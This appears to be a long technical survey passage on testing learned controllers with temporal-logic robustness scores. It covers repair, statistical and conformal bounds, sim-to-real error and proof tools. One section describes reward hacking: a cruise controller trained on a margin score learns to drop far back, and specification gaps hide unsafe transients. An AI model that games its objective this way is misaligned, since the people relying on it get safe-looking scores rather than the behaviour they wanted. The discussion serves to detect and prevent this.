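Protecting the starts that already worked did not reduce the number of repairs on the underwater vehicle, but it reduced them by about a third on the hill car. The researchers also tried following the gradient of a smooth score, but on both systems this produced no change that kept all the protected starts working.

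A region counts as "repaired" if the controller no longer fails from any of 100 starts sampled in it. The search used these same samples, so they are not independent evidence. The verification tool gives stronger evidence, but after the repair it verified only 32 more regions for the underwater vehicle, compared with the 730 counted as repaired. For the hill car, it verified 103 more.

The method does not protect regions where the tool finds no proof and sampling finds no failure. The hill car had 11 such regions before the repair. The repair fixed 123 of the 523 failing regions, which should have left 400, but the paper reports 410. No proven region was lost, so 10 of the 11 unprotected regions must have started to fail.

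### Testing with fresh evidence

Training on a score encourages only what the formula requires. Suppose a cruise controller is trained on "always m ≥ 0", where m is the distance beyond the required gap, and starts with m at 6 metres. If the car falls far behind straight away, the run scores 6, the highest possible score from this start. If it settles at 3 metres beyond the required gap, the run scores only 3. Training therefore favours dropping back, even though the driver wanted the car to follow the traffic.

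Kapoor and colleagues turned to temporal logic partly to avoid reward hacking, in which a controller earns a high reward through unwanted behaviour. A formula is easier to inspect than a hand-tuned reward, but it can still leave something out. Their cruise-control formula requires that the gap eventually stays between 15 and 50, but it sets no limit on the gap before then. A car that nearly hits the one in front and then settles at a gap of 25 scores 10 out of a possible 17.5. The mean score of 7.7 over 30 runs therefore does not show whether the car was safe throughout.

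Training can also fail to improve one margin because a smaller one determines the score. In the same paper, a cart must stay within 0.1 of the centre and its pole must lean less than 12 degrees. The score cannot exceed 0.1, the largest possible margin for the cart's position. If the angle is measured in degrees, the pole can lean by 11.9 degrees without lowering the score.

A new evaluation should start with the exact score instead of a smooth one. If the simulator allows it, the trace should include samples between the controller's commands, where BarrierNet's conditions can fail.

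The test conditions should also be new. Liu, Xiao and Belta point out that a controller can satisfy a formula in training and still fail from starting states it was not trained on. New starting states from the training range test whether the controller works within that range, while harder conditions, such as sharper braking by the car ahead, test whether it works beyond it. Runs used to choose between several trained versions do not count as new, because the chosen version may have done best on them by luck. Failures found by falsification also no longer count as new if the developers then train on them.

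Finally, the evaluation should include requirements that played no part in training. Kapoor and colleagues tested two of their controllers on the simulator's original rewards, which they had not used in training. The controller that balances a pole on a cart earned the maximum reward of 200. The hill-climbing task gives 100 for reaching the top and subtracts a penalty for effort. The mean reward on that task was 89.06, just short of the 90 that counts as solving it. The formula only required the car to reach the top, so the robustness score did not reflect the effort.

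For the cruise controller, the developers could check how close the car stays to its set speed and how hard it brakes. If m stays well above zero but the car rarely gets near its set speed, the controller has probably learned to hang back.

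## From the scores of single runs to a judgement of the controller

Each score so far describes a single run. A cruise controller that keeps 0.4 metres more than the required gap in one test may keep 5 metres more in the next, or come 2 metres too close when the car ahead brakes harder. To judge the controller, a tester has to run it many times and combine the scores. The conclusion then depends on how the tester picks the runs and summarises the scores.

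### Four summaries of many scores

Suppose three controllers each drive 100 runs. Controller A scores 5 metres in 99 runs and −1 in the other, B scores 5 in 90 runs and −1 in the other ten, and C scores 1 in every run.

| Summary | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.94 | 4.40 | 1 |
| Lowest score | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Highest value that at least 90 runs reach | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Mean of the ten lowest scores | 4.4 | −1 | 1 |

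A's mean is (99 × 5 − 1) / 100 = 4.94, almost five times C's, although A broke the requirement once and C never did. The lowest score shows A's failure, but it is the same for B, which fails ten times as often. The quantile in the third row is 5 for both A and B because it does not depend on how bad the worst tenth of the runs are. The tail average in the last row separates A from B, but it still hides A's single failure by averaging it with nine good runs.

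Sakano, An and colleagues (2025), in *ROVER*, use summaries like these to let a regulator assess a robot controller without seeing inside it. The regulator writes safety rules in STL, scores 100 runs, and looks at the mean score, the lowest score and the mean score of the failing runs. The developers then change the reward and train the controller further. In one case study, the controller drives a kart in the video game *Mario Kart*. Whenever the kart leaves the track, it must be back within 60 time steps. These are the results for that rule:

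| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that pass | 8% | 99% |
| Mean score | −17.4 | 0.8 |
| Lowest score | −19 | −19 |
| Mean score of failing runs | −19 | −19 |

Retraining removed almost all the failures, but the remaining one was as bad as those before. The result resembles controller A, since 99 scores of 1 and one of −19 average exactly 0.8. (The paper defines its first summary as a sum, but these figures fit a mean.)

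The regulator is supposed to ask for a closer look at rare, severe failures when the lowest score is far below the mean score of the failing runs. With only one failing run, the two scores are equal, so this test misses the clearest case of a rare, severe failure. The mean score of the failing runs can also get worse while the controller improves. On a rule about accelerating out of sharp turns, the number of failing runs fell from 13 to 5, but their mean score dropped from −1.56 to −2.13, probably because retraining had removed the milder failures.

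According to the paper's tables, the share of passing runs rose by an average of 39.5 percentage points across three rules for the kart and three for a small wheeled robot. The abstract gives 43.8 because one rise of 27 points was counted as 53. Sakano and colleagues give no confidence bounds, and they leave the choice of test conditions and the search for rare events to others. All the kart's runs took place on one unchanging track and differed only through randomness in the controller, so the 99% figure describes performance on that track alone.

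### What 100 independent runs establish

Before making a claim about unrecorded runs, the tester has to state which runs the claim covers. For the cruise controller, the tester could define them by a probability distribution over the starting gap, both cars' speeds, the road surface and how the car ahead brakes. The tester then draws the conditions of each run from this distribution, without regard to the results of earlier runs, so that the runs are independent.

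Let p be the probability that a run drawn this way fails. The probability of 100 passes in a row is (1 − p)^100. If p were 3%, this would be 0.97^100, or about 4.8%. A tester who sees 100 passes in a row can therefore rule out a failure probability of 3% or more at 95% confidence, meaning that this reasoning leads to a false conclusion at most 5% of the time. In general, n runs without a failure give an upper bound on p of roughly 3/n. It takes about 3,000 passes to lower this bound to one failure in 1,000 runs, and about 30,000 to lower it to one in 10,000.

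A single failure weakens the claim. With 99 passes out of 100, like the retrained kart, the bound rises from 3% to about 4.7%.

The scores add a margin to this claim. Suppose exactly 97% of all possible runs would score above some value. The probability that 100 independent runs all score above that value is again 0.97^100, or 4.8%. With about 95% confidence, at least one of the 100 runs scored at or below it, so at least 97% of all possible runs score at least as high as the lowest of the 100. If the lowest score was 0.4 metres, the tester can claim with the same confidence that at least 97% of runs under these conditions keep m at or above 0.4 metres.

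As with a single run, a pass-fail tester could get the same result from the same number of runs by choosing the stricter limit in advance. The other 3% of runs could still include collisions. A lowest score of 4 metres instead of 0.4 would not change the 97%, unless the tester assumes something about how the scores are distributed, such as that very low scores become rarer at a known rate.

The tester can also claim a higher margin for a smaller share of runs. With about 96% confidence, at least 95% of runs score no lower than the second-lowest of the 100 scores.

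### Predicting the next run

Conformal prediction uses the scores of earlier runs to bound the score of a new run. Suppose there are 99 earlier runs, and the new run comes from the same distribution. If we rank all 100 scores from lowest to highest, the new one is equally likely to have any rank, because the new run differs from the others only in when it took place. It therefore has a 5% chance of being among the five lowest, so the fifth-lowest of the 99 earlier scores is a lower bound for the new score with probability at least 95%. If that fifth-lowest score is 0.9 metres, we predict that the next run will satisfy the specification with a margin of at least 0.9 metres. The 95% guarantee holds regardless of the shape of the distribution or how the controller works.

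However, the 95% is an average over all possible sets of 99 earlier runs. A tester who happens to draw mostly easy runs may get a fifth-lowest score that only 92% of new runs reach, while one who draws hard runs may get a score that 98% reach. For continuous scores, fewer than 95% of new runs reach the fifth-lowest score in about 44% of such draws. A tester who wants confidence in the particular set of runs at hand has to use the second-lowest of the 99 scores, which at least 95% of new runs reach with about 96% confidence.

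The prediction also concerns one new run. Over the next 1,000 runs, the tester should expect around 50 to score below the bound.

### Why falsification scores do not count

All these bounds assume that the tests are drawn independently from the stated distribution. A falsification search violates this assumption because it chooses each test based on earlier scores.

Treating a search's simulations as independent runs can make the estimated failure probability too high or too low. Song and colleagues' Nelder–Mead search broke a fuel controller trained with PPO after about seven simulations on average, but this does not mean that one drive in seven goes wrong, because the search steered towards failures. Their simulated annealing runs never broke the same controller in up to 9,000 simulations. Independent runs with that result would have put the failure probability below about one in 3,000,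 but these runs show only that this search did not find the failures.

A violation found by a search still proves that the controller can fail under permitted conditions, which a random sample may never reveal. A tester can report the violation alongside the random runs but can't count it among them.

### Robustness risk

Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, extend quantiles and tail averages from the recorded runs to all the runs a system might produce. They flip the sign of the score, so that a larger number is worse, and treat the result as a cost. The robustness risk is a measure of how large this cost can get. The two measures they use come from finance:

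- The value-at-risk at level 0.9 is the smallest number that the cost does not exceed in at least 90% of runs. A value of −0.09 means that at least 90% of runs score 0.09 or more.
- The conditional value-at-risk at level 0.9 is the average cost of the worst 10% of runs.

The true values are unknown, so the researchers compute upper bounds from N independent runs. For the value-at-risk at level β, they take the quantile of the recorded costs at the slightly higher level β + c, where

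c = √( ln(π²N² / (3δ)) / (2N) )

and δ is the accepted probability of error. With 50,000 runs and δ = 0.05, c is 0.016, so the bound is the recorded cost that 91.6% of runs do not exceed. The bound on the tail average also requires a known limit on how bad a score can be, because one terrible run missing from the sample could otherwise lower the true average by any amount. Anyone who wants to reuse that second formula should know that the paper prints it with the level and its complement exchanged. Used literally at level 0.9, it bounds the average of the worst 90% of runs.

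The first case study is a small autonomous race car that has to get round a right-hand bend in a hallway without coming too close to the walls. It measures distances with 21 laser beams. The researchers trained six neural-network controllers in simulation, then ran each one 50,000 times with three different models of the laser sensor. The first is the one they used in training, with a little noise. In the second, five random beams give wrong readings throughout a run, as if they had bounced off a shiny surface. The third is a neural network trained to imitate recordings from a real car. The table shows the value-at-risk with its sign flipped back, so each number is a score that, with 95% confidence, at least 90% of runs reach:

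| Controller | Sensor model used in training | Five beams wrong | Imitation of the real sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.091 | −0.111 | −0.122 |
| 2 | 0.059 | −0.084 | −0.085 |
| 3 | 0.037 | −0.165 | −0.119 |
| 4 | 0.091 | −0.026 | −0.106 |
| 5 | 0.067 | −0.041 | −0.080 |
| 6 | 0.050 | −0.030 | −0.055 |

All six controllers look safe only with the sensor model used in their training, not with either of the other two. The ranking also changes between the first column and the last. Controller 1 falls from best to worst and controller 6 rises from fifth to first, so the highest scores in the training simulator would have been a poor basis for choosing a controller.

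With five beams wrong, controller 4 has the best quantile of the six, but its worst 10% of runs average −0.106, which is worse than the averages for controllers 5 and 6. This was some indication that it might do less well with the imitation sensor, where it came fourth. Cleaveland and colleagues take this as a reason to look at the tail as well as at typical runs.

### From the model to the real system

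The same paper bounds how much the risk can rise when the controller moves from a model to the real system. If, under the same random conditions, the two systems' traces differ by at most Δ at every moment, the score can fall by at most Δ, for the same reason that a trace inside the tube keeps its verdict. The risk therefore rises by at most Δ. If one controller's risk is at least 2Δ lower than another's on the model, it is also no higher on the real system.

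Δ is hard to find. One way is to work out how strongly the physics, the sensor and the network can each amplify a difference in one time step, and add this up over the run, but the resulting bound grows with every step. A second way applies to systems whose nearby traces converge. A fixed bound exists for these systems, but a tester has to show that the system has this property. A third way is to run both systems from the same starting conditions and measure how far apart the traces get.

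Cleaveland and colleagues measured the difference in 5,000 pairs of race car runs, with the five-beam model as the starting point and the imitation sensor as the target. The largest differences were between 2.6 and 2.9, while the margins in the table above are around 0.1. Adding such a large Δ makes the bound far too pessimistic to be useful. This Δ is also an estimate, since a pair outside the sample could differ more.

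They tighten the bound by treating the difference as random and adding its risk instead of its largest value. The resulting bounds on the risk range from 0.8 to 2.0, which is still 12 to 21 times the risks they measured directly. However, controllers 5 and 6 rank as the best two under both the bounds and the direct measurements.

The proof of the tighter bound assumes that the risk of a sum never exceeds the sum of the risks. This holds for the tail average but can fail for a quantile. For example, if the model scores badly in 6% of runs and the model and the real system diverge in a different 6%, neither problem alone affects a 90% quantile, but together they affect 12% of runs, enough to change it. The paper applies the theorem to both measures, so its quantile bounds are unproven. The researchers acknowledge that a tester who can run the real system often enough to measure the difference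 could score those runs directly.

In the second case study, four controllers steer an underwater vehicle along a pipeline. If the vehicle leaves a given range of distances from the pipe, it has to return within a set time. The researchers trained the controllers on a simplified model and tested them for 5,000 runs on that model and 300 on a detailed physics simulator, at three minutes per run. The four controllers differ in a distance setting in their reward. Here are the results, again with the signs flipped back:

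| Setting | Quantile, model | Quantile, simulator | Tail average, model | Tail average, simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.1 | 7.9 | 7.0 | 4.4 |
| 15 | 1.9 | −5.1 | −2.3 | −13.1 |
| 30 | 8.3 | 6.0 | 5.3 | −8.8 |
| 50 | 10.1 | 8.4 | 7.4 | 5.5 |

This time the model correctly identified the two best controllers and the worst one. A quantile alone is not enough to judge a controller. On the simulator, the controller with setting 30 has a quantile of 6.0, which suggests a comfortable margin, but its worst 10% of runs average −8.8.

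With the simulator's 300 runs, c is 0.16 and β + c is 1.06. No quantile exists above level 1, so the published formula gives no bound for fewer than about 900 runs. The figures in the simulator's quantile column must come from some other calculation, and we can't assume that they hold with 95% confidence. The argument that gave the lowest-score bound does work for 300 runs, and the bound would be about the 21st-lowest score.

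### When the conditions change

All the sampling bounds hold only for the distribution of conditions used in testing. Suppose a cruise controller passes 100 independent runs, 90 on dry roads and 10 on wet ones. With 95% confidence, its failure probability for this mixture is below 3%. But at the same confidence level, the ten passes on wet roads only rule out failure probabilities above about 26% there. If the manufacturer then sells the car in a rainy country, the 3% bound no longer applies. Testing wet and dry roads separately, with enough runs of each, avoids this problem, but only for conditions that the tester thought of.

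Developers can also cause a shift by changing the controller's settings, because the car then reaches situations that the earlier recordings do not represent. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2026) describes this as a weakness of conformal prediction in control. Robust versions allow for some change, but they need recordings made beforehand and extra assumptions about the system. Other versions adjust their bounds during operation, but their guarantees hold only on average over time, so the bounds may be wrong for long stretches.

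### Certifying a margin during operation

Trakas and colleagues propose to test a margin while the system runs. Their method applies to a controller with a safety filter, a program that corrects unsafe commands before the system carries them out. The filter uses a function h that is at or above zero in safe states. For the cruise controller, h could be m. At every step, a model predicts the next value of h, and the filter accepts only commands for which

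predicted next h − c ≥ (1 − γ)·(current h)

The constant γ sets how fast h may fall, and c is the margin for errors in the model. If m is now 2 metres, γ is 0.1 and c is 0.3, the model has to predict an m of at least 2.1 metres. The real m will then be at least 1.8 metres, as long as it is no more than 0.3 metres below the prediction.

This margin differs from an STL score. The filter uses c before each action to allow for the prediction error of one step, whereas a tester computes a score from a finished run. A high score is good, but a high c makes the system overcautious, so the researchers look for the smallest c that is large enough.

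To test a candidate c, the method keeps a running measure of the evidence for it, called an e-value, which starts at 1. In the example, the question is whether the prediction error exceeds c in fewer than 10% of steps. After each step, the method multiplies the e-value by 1.05 if the error stayed within c and by 0.55 if it did not. If the true probability of exceeding c were 10% or more at every step, the e-value would not grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 would be at most 1 in 20. Reaching 20 therefore certifies c at 95% confidence. This takes 62 steps if the error never exceeds c.

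A tester who commits to exactly 29 steps in advance can draw the same conclusion if none of them exceeds c, because 0.9^29 is just under 5%. But that tester may not look at the results and then decide to continue. A tester who uses the e-value may check after every step and stop at any time, and the steps do not have to be independent. A tester could apply the same procedure to whole runs by recording whether each run's score was below a chosen value.

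The certificate shows that the probability was below 10% at some moment during the test, but not at which moment. To rely on c now, the system needs a known or estimated limit on how much the probability can have risen since then, based on how far its state and commands have moved and how much the disturbances may have changed. The method also starts new tests at regular intervals. When no certificate applies, it falls back on a large margin that the designers already know to be safe.

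The researchers tested the method on a simulated robot in a maze. The robot took 54.4 seconds on average with the large margin throughout, and 51.3 seconds with the least conservative version of the method, which cut the average margin by about half. In these tests, the probability that h falls faster than the filter's condition allows could be as high as 30% per step. Such a fall is usually harmless, because h can stay well above zero, but the guarantee for a whole run is weak. At 30% per step, the paper's upper bound on the probability of ever leaving the safe states reaches 100% within 11 steps after the robot first leaves the large margin.

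### Proofs over all starting states

No number of sampled runs can rule out failure entirely. A proof covers every starting state in a region and needs no confidence level. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, present the results of a yearly competition for tools that attempt such proofs for neural-network controllers, a sister event of the falsification competition. Four tools took part in 2026 (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach), with 12 benchmark systems.

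One of these is a cruise control whose network has five layers of 20 neurons. The car ahead starts 79 to 100 metres away and suddenly slows down. For the next 5 seconds, the gap must be at least 10 metres plus the distance the controlled car covers in 1.4 seconds. All four tools proved this for every permitted starting state, taking between 0.1 and 3.2 seconds. Such a proof also gives a margin, because at each moment the smallest possible gap minus the largest possible required gap is a lower bound on m. The smallest of these bounds is a lower bound on the score of every run.

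Here are the results for some of the benchmarks:

| System | State variables | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | keep the safe gap for 5 s | proved by all four tools |
| Quadrotor | 12 | reach and hold a height within 5 s | proved by CORA in 33 s and CROWN-Reach in 58 min |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle | 4 | reach the goal after 6 s without touching the obstacle | proved for two controllers |
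| Spacecraft docking | 4 | respect a speed limit for 40 s | not proved |
| Airplane | 12 | stay within limits on position and angles for 2 s | disproved by three tools |

In Akinwande and colleagues' comparison, no tool certified a quadrotor with twelve state variables. CROWN-Reach had to divide the starting states into 1,024 pieces, and JuliaReach succeeded only when each starting range was a hundredth of its normal width. The outcome therefore seems to depend on the tool and its settings.

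Training also affects how long a proof takes. The robot that avoids an obstacle has two controllers, one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and one trained on whole sets of states at a time. CORA took 412 seconds to prove the requirement for the first and 2.3 seconds for the second.

All the networks in the competition are small, with at most 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers, and none steers from camera images. The docking task has remained unsolved for another year because its speed limit depends on the distance in a way that the tools handle badly.

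A proof also holds only for the equations it assumes. In the pendulum benchmark, the network updates its command every 0.05 seconds. Three tools proved that it meets its requirement. The fourth, immrax, can only treat the network as reacting continuously, and under that assumption it found a violation by the same network. The cruise-control proof covers only one braking manoeuvre for 5 seconds, not stop-and-go traffic, sensor faults or the full 50 seconds of the running example, all of which a tester can include in a random sample.

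Proof and testing can be combined. JuliaReach could prove the docking requirement once it halved the ranges of both starting velocities. If all starting velocities are equally likely, this smaller region contains a quarter of the starting states. A tester could draw all 100 runs from the remaining three quarters. If they all pass, the failure probability is below 3% there and below about 2.2% overall, provided the equations are right.

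## How to read a small positive score

The cruise controller's run scored 0.4 metres, so the recorded trace satisfied the requirement. Later findings about the sensor or the simulator cannot change this, because the score was computed from the recorded numbers alone. The score does not establish whether the car itself kept its distance during the run, or whether it would do so again in a similar run. Few people would worry about whether the car kept its distance if the score were 4 metres, but at 0.4 metres the answer depends on how much the recording can differ from what the car did.

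### Between the samples

The margin m can drop below zero between two samples without the recording showing it. Suppose the speeds of the two cars never differ by more than 5 metres per second and the required gap is fixed, so m changes by at most 5 metres per second. If the five samples of the running example were the whole recording, they would be 12.5 seconds apart, and m could change by 62.5 metres from one to the next. Suppose instead that the recording has many samples per second and the lowest sampled value of m is still 0.4 metres.

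Fainekos and Pappas work out how close together the samples need to be, in a result that goes back to *Robust Sampling for MITL Specifications* (Fainekos, 2007). Let E be the most the signal can change within one sampling step. If the samples score more than E on a slightly stricter version of the formula, the signal satisfied the original formula in continuous time, including between samples.

With a sample every 0.1 seconds, E is 0.5 metres, and a score of 0.4 is not enough. With a sample every 0.05 seconds, E is 0.25 metres, and 0.4 is enough. The theorem has some further conditions:

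- The limit on the rate of change must hold throughout the run. If another car cuts in, the gap shrinks by many metres at once, and no sampling step makes E small.
- The time bounds become stricter by one step. "Always" intervals grow at both ends and "eventually" intervals shrink at both ends. With steps of 0.05 seconds, eventually[0,2] becomes eventually[0.05,1.95], and always[0,50] becomes always[0,50.05], since the recording has nothing before time zero.
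- The step must be shorter than every time interval in both versions of the formula. A step below a third of the shortest original interval is short enough. A requirement about one exact instant can't meet this condition.
- All intervals must be finite, and the recording must last longer than the stricter formula needs, which here means more than 50.05 seconds. The last sample must come less than one step before the end.

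The last two conditions stop a formula from passing just because data is missing. In one of Fainekos and Pappas's examples, a condition has to hold from 2.2 to 4.2 seconds. The recording ends at 2.4 seconds and has a sample every half second, which puts the last sample at 2.0 seconds. No sample lies in the interval, so the ordinary rules count the "always" as satisfied.

A run whose score is too low for the theorem may still have satisfied the requirement between samples. For a plain "always" on one margin, a simpler argument works with half the score the theorem requires. Every moment lies within half a step of some sample, so with steps of 0.1 seconds, m can be at most 0.25 metres below its value at the nearest sample. A score of 0.4 at that sampling rate therefore shows that m never fell below 0.15 metres. The theorem requires a higher score because it also covers nested formulas.

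Fainekos and Pappas prove a second version for evenly spaced samples whose time step divides every time bound in the formula. This version leaves the time bounds unchanged and applies to the cruise requirement. The continuous signal's score lies within E of the sampled score, so a sampled score below −E proves a violation. This adds little for "always", since one negative sample already proves a violation. It matters for "eventually", because the event may have happened between samples.

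### Adding the other errors

Now suppose that the trace came from a simulator and the tester wants to judge the real car. From tests on a track, the tester assumes that the simulated m and the measured m differ by at most 0.3 metres at any moment of the same run. The instrument on the track can itself be wrong by 0.1 metres. The error bound is the sum:

| Source of error | Largest error (metres) |
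|---|---|
| Movement between samples, 0.05 seconds apart | 0.25 |
| Sensor | 0.10 |
| Simulator mismatch | 0.30 |
| Total | 0.65 |

If all three errors go the wrong way at once, the real m could have been as low as 0.4 − 0.65 = −0.25 metres. The verdict on the real car is therefore open. It is not negative, because the real car may equally have kept more distance than the simulated one. With this error bound, every score falls into one of three zones:

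| Score of the recorded trace | Recorded trace | Real behaviour in the same run |
|---|---|---|
| above 0.65 metres | passes | passes |
| from −0.65 to 0.65 metres | passes or fails, depending on the sign | open |
| below −0.65 metres | fails | fails |

A score of −0.3 metres is as inconclusive about the real car as a score of 0.3 metres, although the recorded trace failed the specification in the first case and satisfied it in the second.

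Faster sampling cannot show whether the controller in the example satisfies its specification. The sensor error and the simulator mismatch already add up to 0.4 metres, which equals the score, so any movement between samples takes the total above it. The tester has to improve the sensor or the simulator.

Adding the largest errors is cautious, because they rarely all occur at the same moment. Engineers often combine independent random errors by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which here gives 0.403 metres. But that only estimates a typical combined error, and it doesn't suit errors that are always in the same direction, such as those from a simulator whose brakes always work slightly too well.

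### Where a mismatch figure comes from

The 0.3 metres is the weakest number in the table. *Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (Qin, Hashemi and colleagues, 2023) gives it an exact meaning for systems with random behaviour. Two systems conform if, given the same input, the distance between their traces stays below a threshold ε with probability above 1 − δ.

Scores then carry over from one system to the other, a property Qin and colleagues call transference. Suppose the simulated car scores at least 0.5 metres in 95% of runs, and the simulated and real m stay within 0.3 metres of each other in 99% of runs. At most 5% + 1% = 6% of runs break either condition, so the real car scores at least 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 metres in at least 94% of runs.

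The comparison uses individual traces because comparing probability distributions can mislead. If one model always outputs 0 and another always outputs 0.1, their traces always differ by only 0.1, but the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of the difference between distributions, is infinite. If two models each independently output a random number from the same distribution between 0 and 100, the divergence is zero, although their outputs in a given run can be almost 100 apart.

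Measuring the distance between traces is harder with a real system. Cleaveland and colleagues point out that both runs in a pair need the same random conditions, which a tester can arrange with two simulators but perhaps not with a simulator and a real car. They measured distances between simulators, and these were large. For the underwater vehicle with distance setting 10, the traces from the simple model and the detailed simulator differed by up to 20.5 over 300 pairs of runs. Subtracting this from the model's quantile of 10.1 gives a lower bound of −10.4, far below the 7.9 on the detailed simulator. The bound is low because the distance counts every deviation, including those that don't matter to the requirement.

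*Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (Akella, Ubellacker and Ames, 2022) avoids this by comparing scores instead of traces. One search looks for the permitted test with the lowest mean score in the simulator, and another looks for the permitted test where the simulated and real scores differ most on average. If the lowest simulated mean is 0.4 and the largest average difference is 0.3, the real robot's mean score is at least 0.1 in every permitted test. Both searches fit a statistical model to the results so far and return bounds that hold with a chosen probability, under assumptions about how smoothly the scores vary. In trials on a real four-legged robot, the Unitree A1, the gap between simulated and real scores depended on the environment in which the robot walked.

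The method treats the controller as a black box, so it would also work for a learned one. But the bound is on the mean score for each test, so individual runs can still score below zero.

In a second paper, *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (Akella, Ubellacker and Ames, 2022), the same team adds the measured gap to the model as an uncertainty and then verifies the controller in simulation, so they need hardware runs only to measure the gap. They demonstrate this on a four-legged robot and on the Robotarium, a test bed for small mobile robots.

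The mismatch between a model and the real system can vary during a run. In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) describe it as a function of the system's state and the controller's command. They use a detailed simulator as the "real" system and run it many times from each of a grid of states. They then compare the average next state with a simple model's prediction and fit a function that bounds the difference everywhere. Because the function bounds only the error in the average next state, a single step can deviate by more.

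When the error varies from moment to moment, a tester checking an "always" requirement can subtract each moment's own error before taking the minimum. Suppose the simulated m is accurate to 0.3 metres at the closest approach but only to 1 metre at the other four samples. Leaving other errors aside, the samples 6.0, 3.1, 0.4, 1.8 and 5.2 become 5.0, 2.1, 0.1, 0.8 and 4.2. The minimum is 0.1 metres, whereas subtracting 1 metre from every sample would give −0.6.

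However the tester measures the mismatch, the largest difference in a handful of runs is probably not the largest possible. *Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2014) describes how to search for an input that, when given to both the model and the implementation, drives their outputs too far apart. The method allows one tolerance for differences in value and another for differences in timing. Without the timing tolerance, if m is changing by 5 metres per second, a real car that reacts 0.06 seconds later than the simulated one uses up the 0.3 metres.

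For learned controllers, the sensor model can matter as much as the physics. The six race car controllers had positive margins under the sensor model used in training but lost them under one that imitated a real car's recordings. To test which model was more realistic, Cleaveland and colleagues fed real laser recordings to the controllers and compared the steering commands with those from each simulation. The imitation model's commands were two to six times closer to those from the real recordings than the training model's were, measured by how much one distribution would have to shift to match the other. The comparison used only the first three seconds of each real recording, when the car was on a straight. It gives no error bound in metres, but it is a good reason to distrust the positive margins.

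### Whether a similar run would pass

Even if the error bound were zero, a positive score would show only that one run satisfied the specification, and chance alone could make another run fail. Sangeerth and colleagues tested a controller for the TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, that earlier work had designed on the assumption that the simulator was not random. They ran it 1,000 times from the same position and heading in a simulator with random effects, and the robot hit an obstacle in 44 of the runs.

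A tester who recorded only one run would have had about a 96% chance of seeing a pass. The chance of every run passing would have been about 41% for 20 runs and about 1% for 100. At 95% confidence, a single pass rules out only failure probabilities above 95%, so a claim about similar runs needs many runs and confidence bounds calculated from them.

A small score helps a tester decide which runs to repeat. If m came within 0.4 metres of zero from one starting state and within 5 metres from another, the first is usually the better place to look for failures. But this is only a guide, because a controller can switch behaviour abruptly near a run that scored well.

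### Four reasons for a small score

A small score can arise in at least four ways, which call for different responses:

| Cause | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| A near miss | m drops to 0.4 metres behind a braking car | Find the predicate and moment that set the score, then repeat the run with slightly harder braking. |
| A ceiling | The robot must stop within 0.1 metres of a target | Calculate the highest score that any run could get. |
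| A conservative score | Two overlapping driving modes split one permitted range | Merge the overlapping ranges and score the trace again. |
| A nearly triggered condition | The car ahead brakes almost hard enough to require a response | Count how often the trigger was true. |

Only a near miss means that the controller came close to doing something wrong.

Readers can easily overlook the maximum score that a specification allows. A robot that must stop within 0.1 metres of a target can score at most 0.1, so a score of 0.09 is nearly perfect, although it is smaller than the cruise controller's 0.4.

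One of Akella and colleagues' examples has such a ceiling. A robot has to reach a circular goal region in time and avoid an obstacle, so its score can never exceed the radius of the goal region, however far it stays from the obstacle. (The formula printed in the paper takes the minimum over time for both parts, which would require the robot to be in the goal region from the start. Reaching the goal needs a maximum.)

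The starting state can also cap the score, because "always" includes the first moment. If m is lowest at the first sample, the score reflects the test set-up and not the controller's driving.

A test cannot confirm success if the highest possible score is smaller than the measurement error bound. For example, if a robot must stop within 0.1 metres of a target, its score cannot exceed 0.1 metres. If its position is uncertain by 0.65 metres, no run can show that it stopped close enough, and further training will not help. The tester needs a more accurate way to measure the position.

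### Requiring a minimum margin

The three zones suggest accepting a run only if its score is above the error bound, which is 0.65 metres for the cruise controller. Like any minimum score, this rule amounts to a pass-fail test with stricter limits, but each accepted run supports a claim about the real car as long as the error bound is right. A regulator can also set the minimum score before the tests, which makes it harder to explain away an awkward result afterwards.

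The main objection is that a minimum margin can reward needless caution, such as staying far behind the car ahead. Other cars may then keep pulling into the gap. The required gap may also already include a safety allowance, so that adding the minimum margin counts the same risk twice.

A minimum margin can make a specification impossible to meet. Suppose a second requirement is that the car stay close to the required gap, with m at most 1 metre. The two margins, m and 1 − m, always add up to 1 metre, so the smaller one is never above 0.5 metres. No controller can therefore meet a minimum of 0.65 metres on both requirements. A car that holds m at exactly 0.5 metres does as well as the specification allows, yet it fails the minimum on both.

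These objections apply more to large or arbitrary minimums than to the rule itself. A minimum equal to the error bound has a clear purpose, and it falls when the tester improves the sensor or the simulator. Any margin beyond that does not strengthen the claim about the tested run, though it may protect against errors that nobody thought of. The rule works better as a condition for acceptance than as a goal for training. If developers train on the score, they can cap the reward at the minimum so that the controller gets no extra reward for dropping back further. When two requirements conflict, the tester has to reduce the error or decide which requirement needs the guarantee more.

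### A margin enforced during flight

A program can also enforce a margin while the system runs. Beirami and Islam (2026), in *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control*, tried this on a simulated F-16 fighter. They used reinforcement learning to train a neural network to set the throttle so that the aircraft holds a commanded airspeed, normally 500 feet per second. Each run lasts 60 seconds, and the airspeed must stay within 5% of the command for the last 10 seconds. The training reward did not include this requirement.

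Their filter checks every throttle command before it takes effect:

1. A linear formula predicts the airspeed 0.1 seconds ahead from the current airspeed, engine power and throttle.
2. The filter surrounds the prediction with an interval. Its width comes from flights under normal conditions, where 70% of the prediction errors were no larger.
3. It repeats the prediction for six steps, or 0.6 seconds, and computes the lowest score that any airspeed in the intervals would give.
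4. It looks for a throttle setting within reach of the current one that keeps this lowest score above zero. If no setting does, it picks the one with the highest value.

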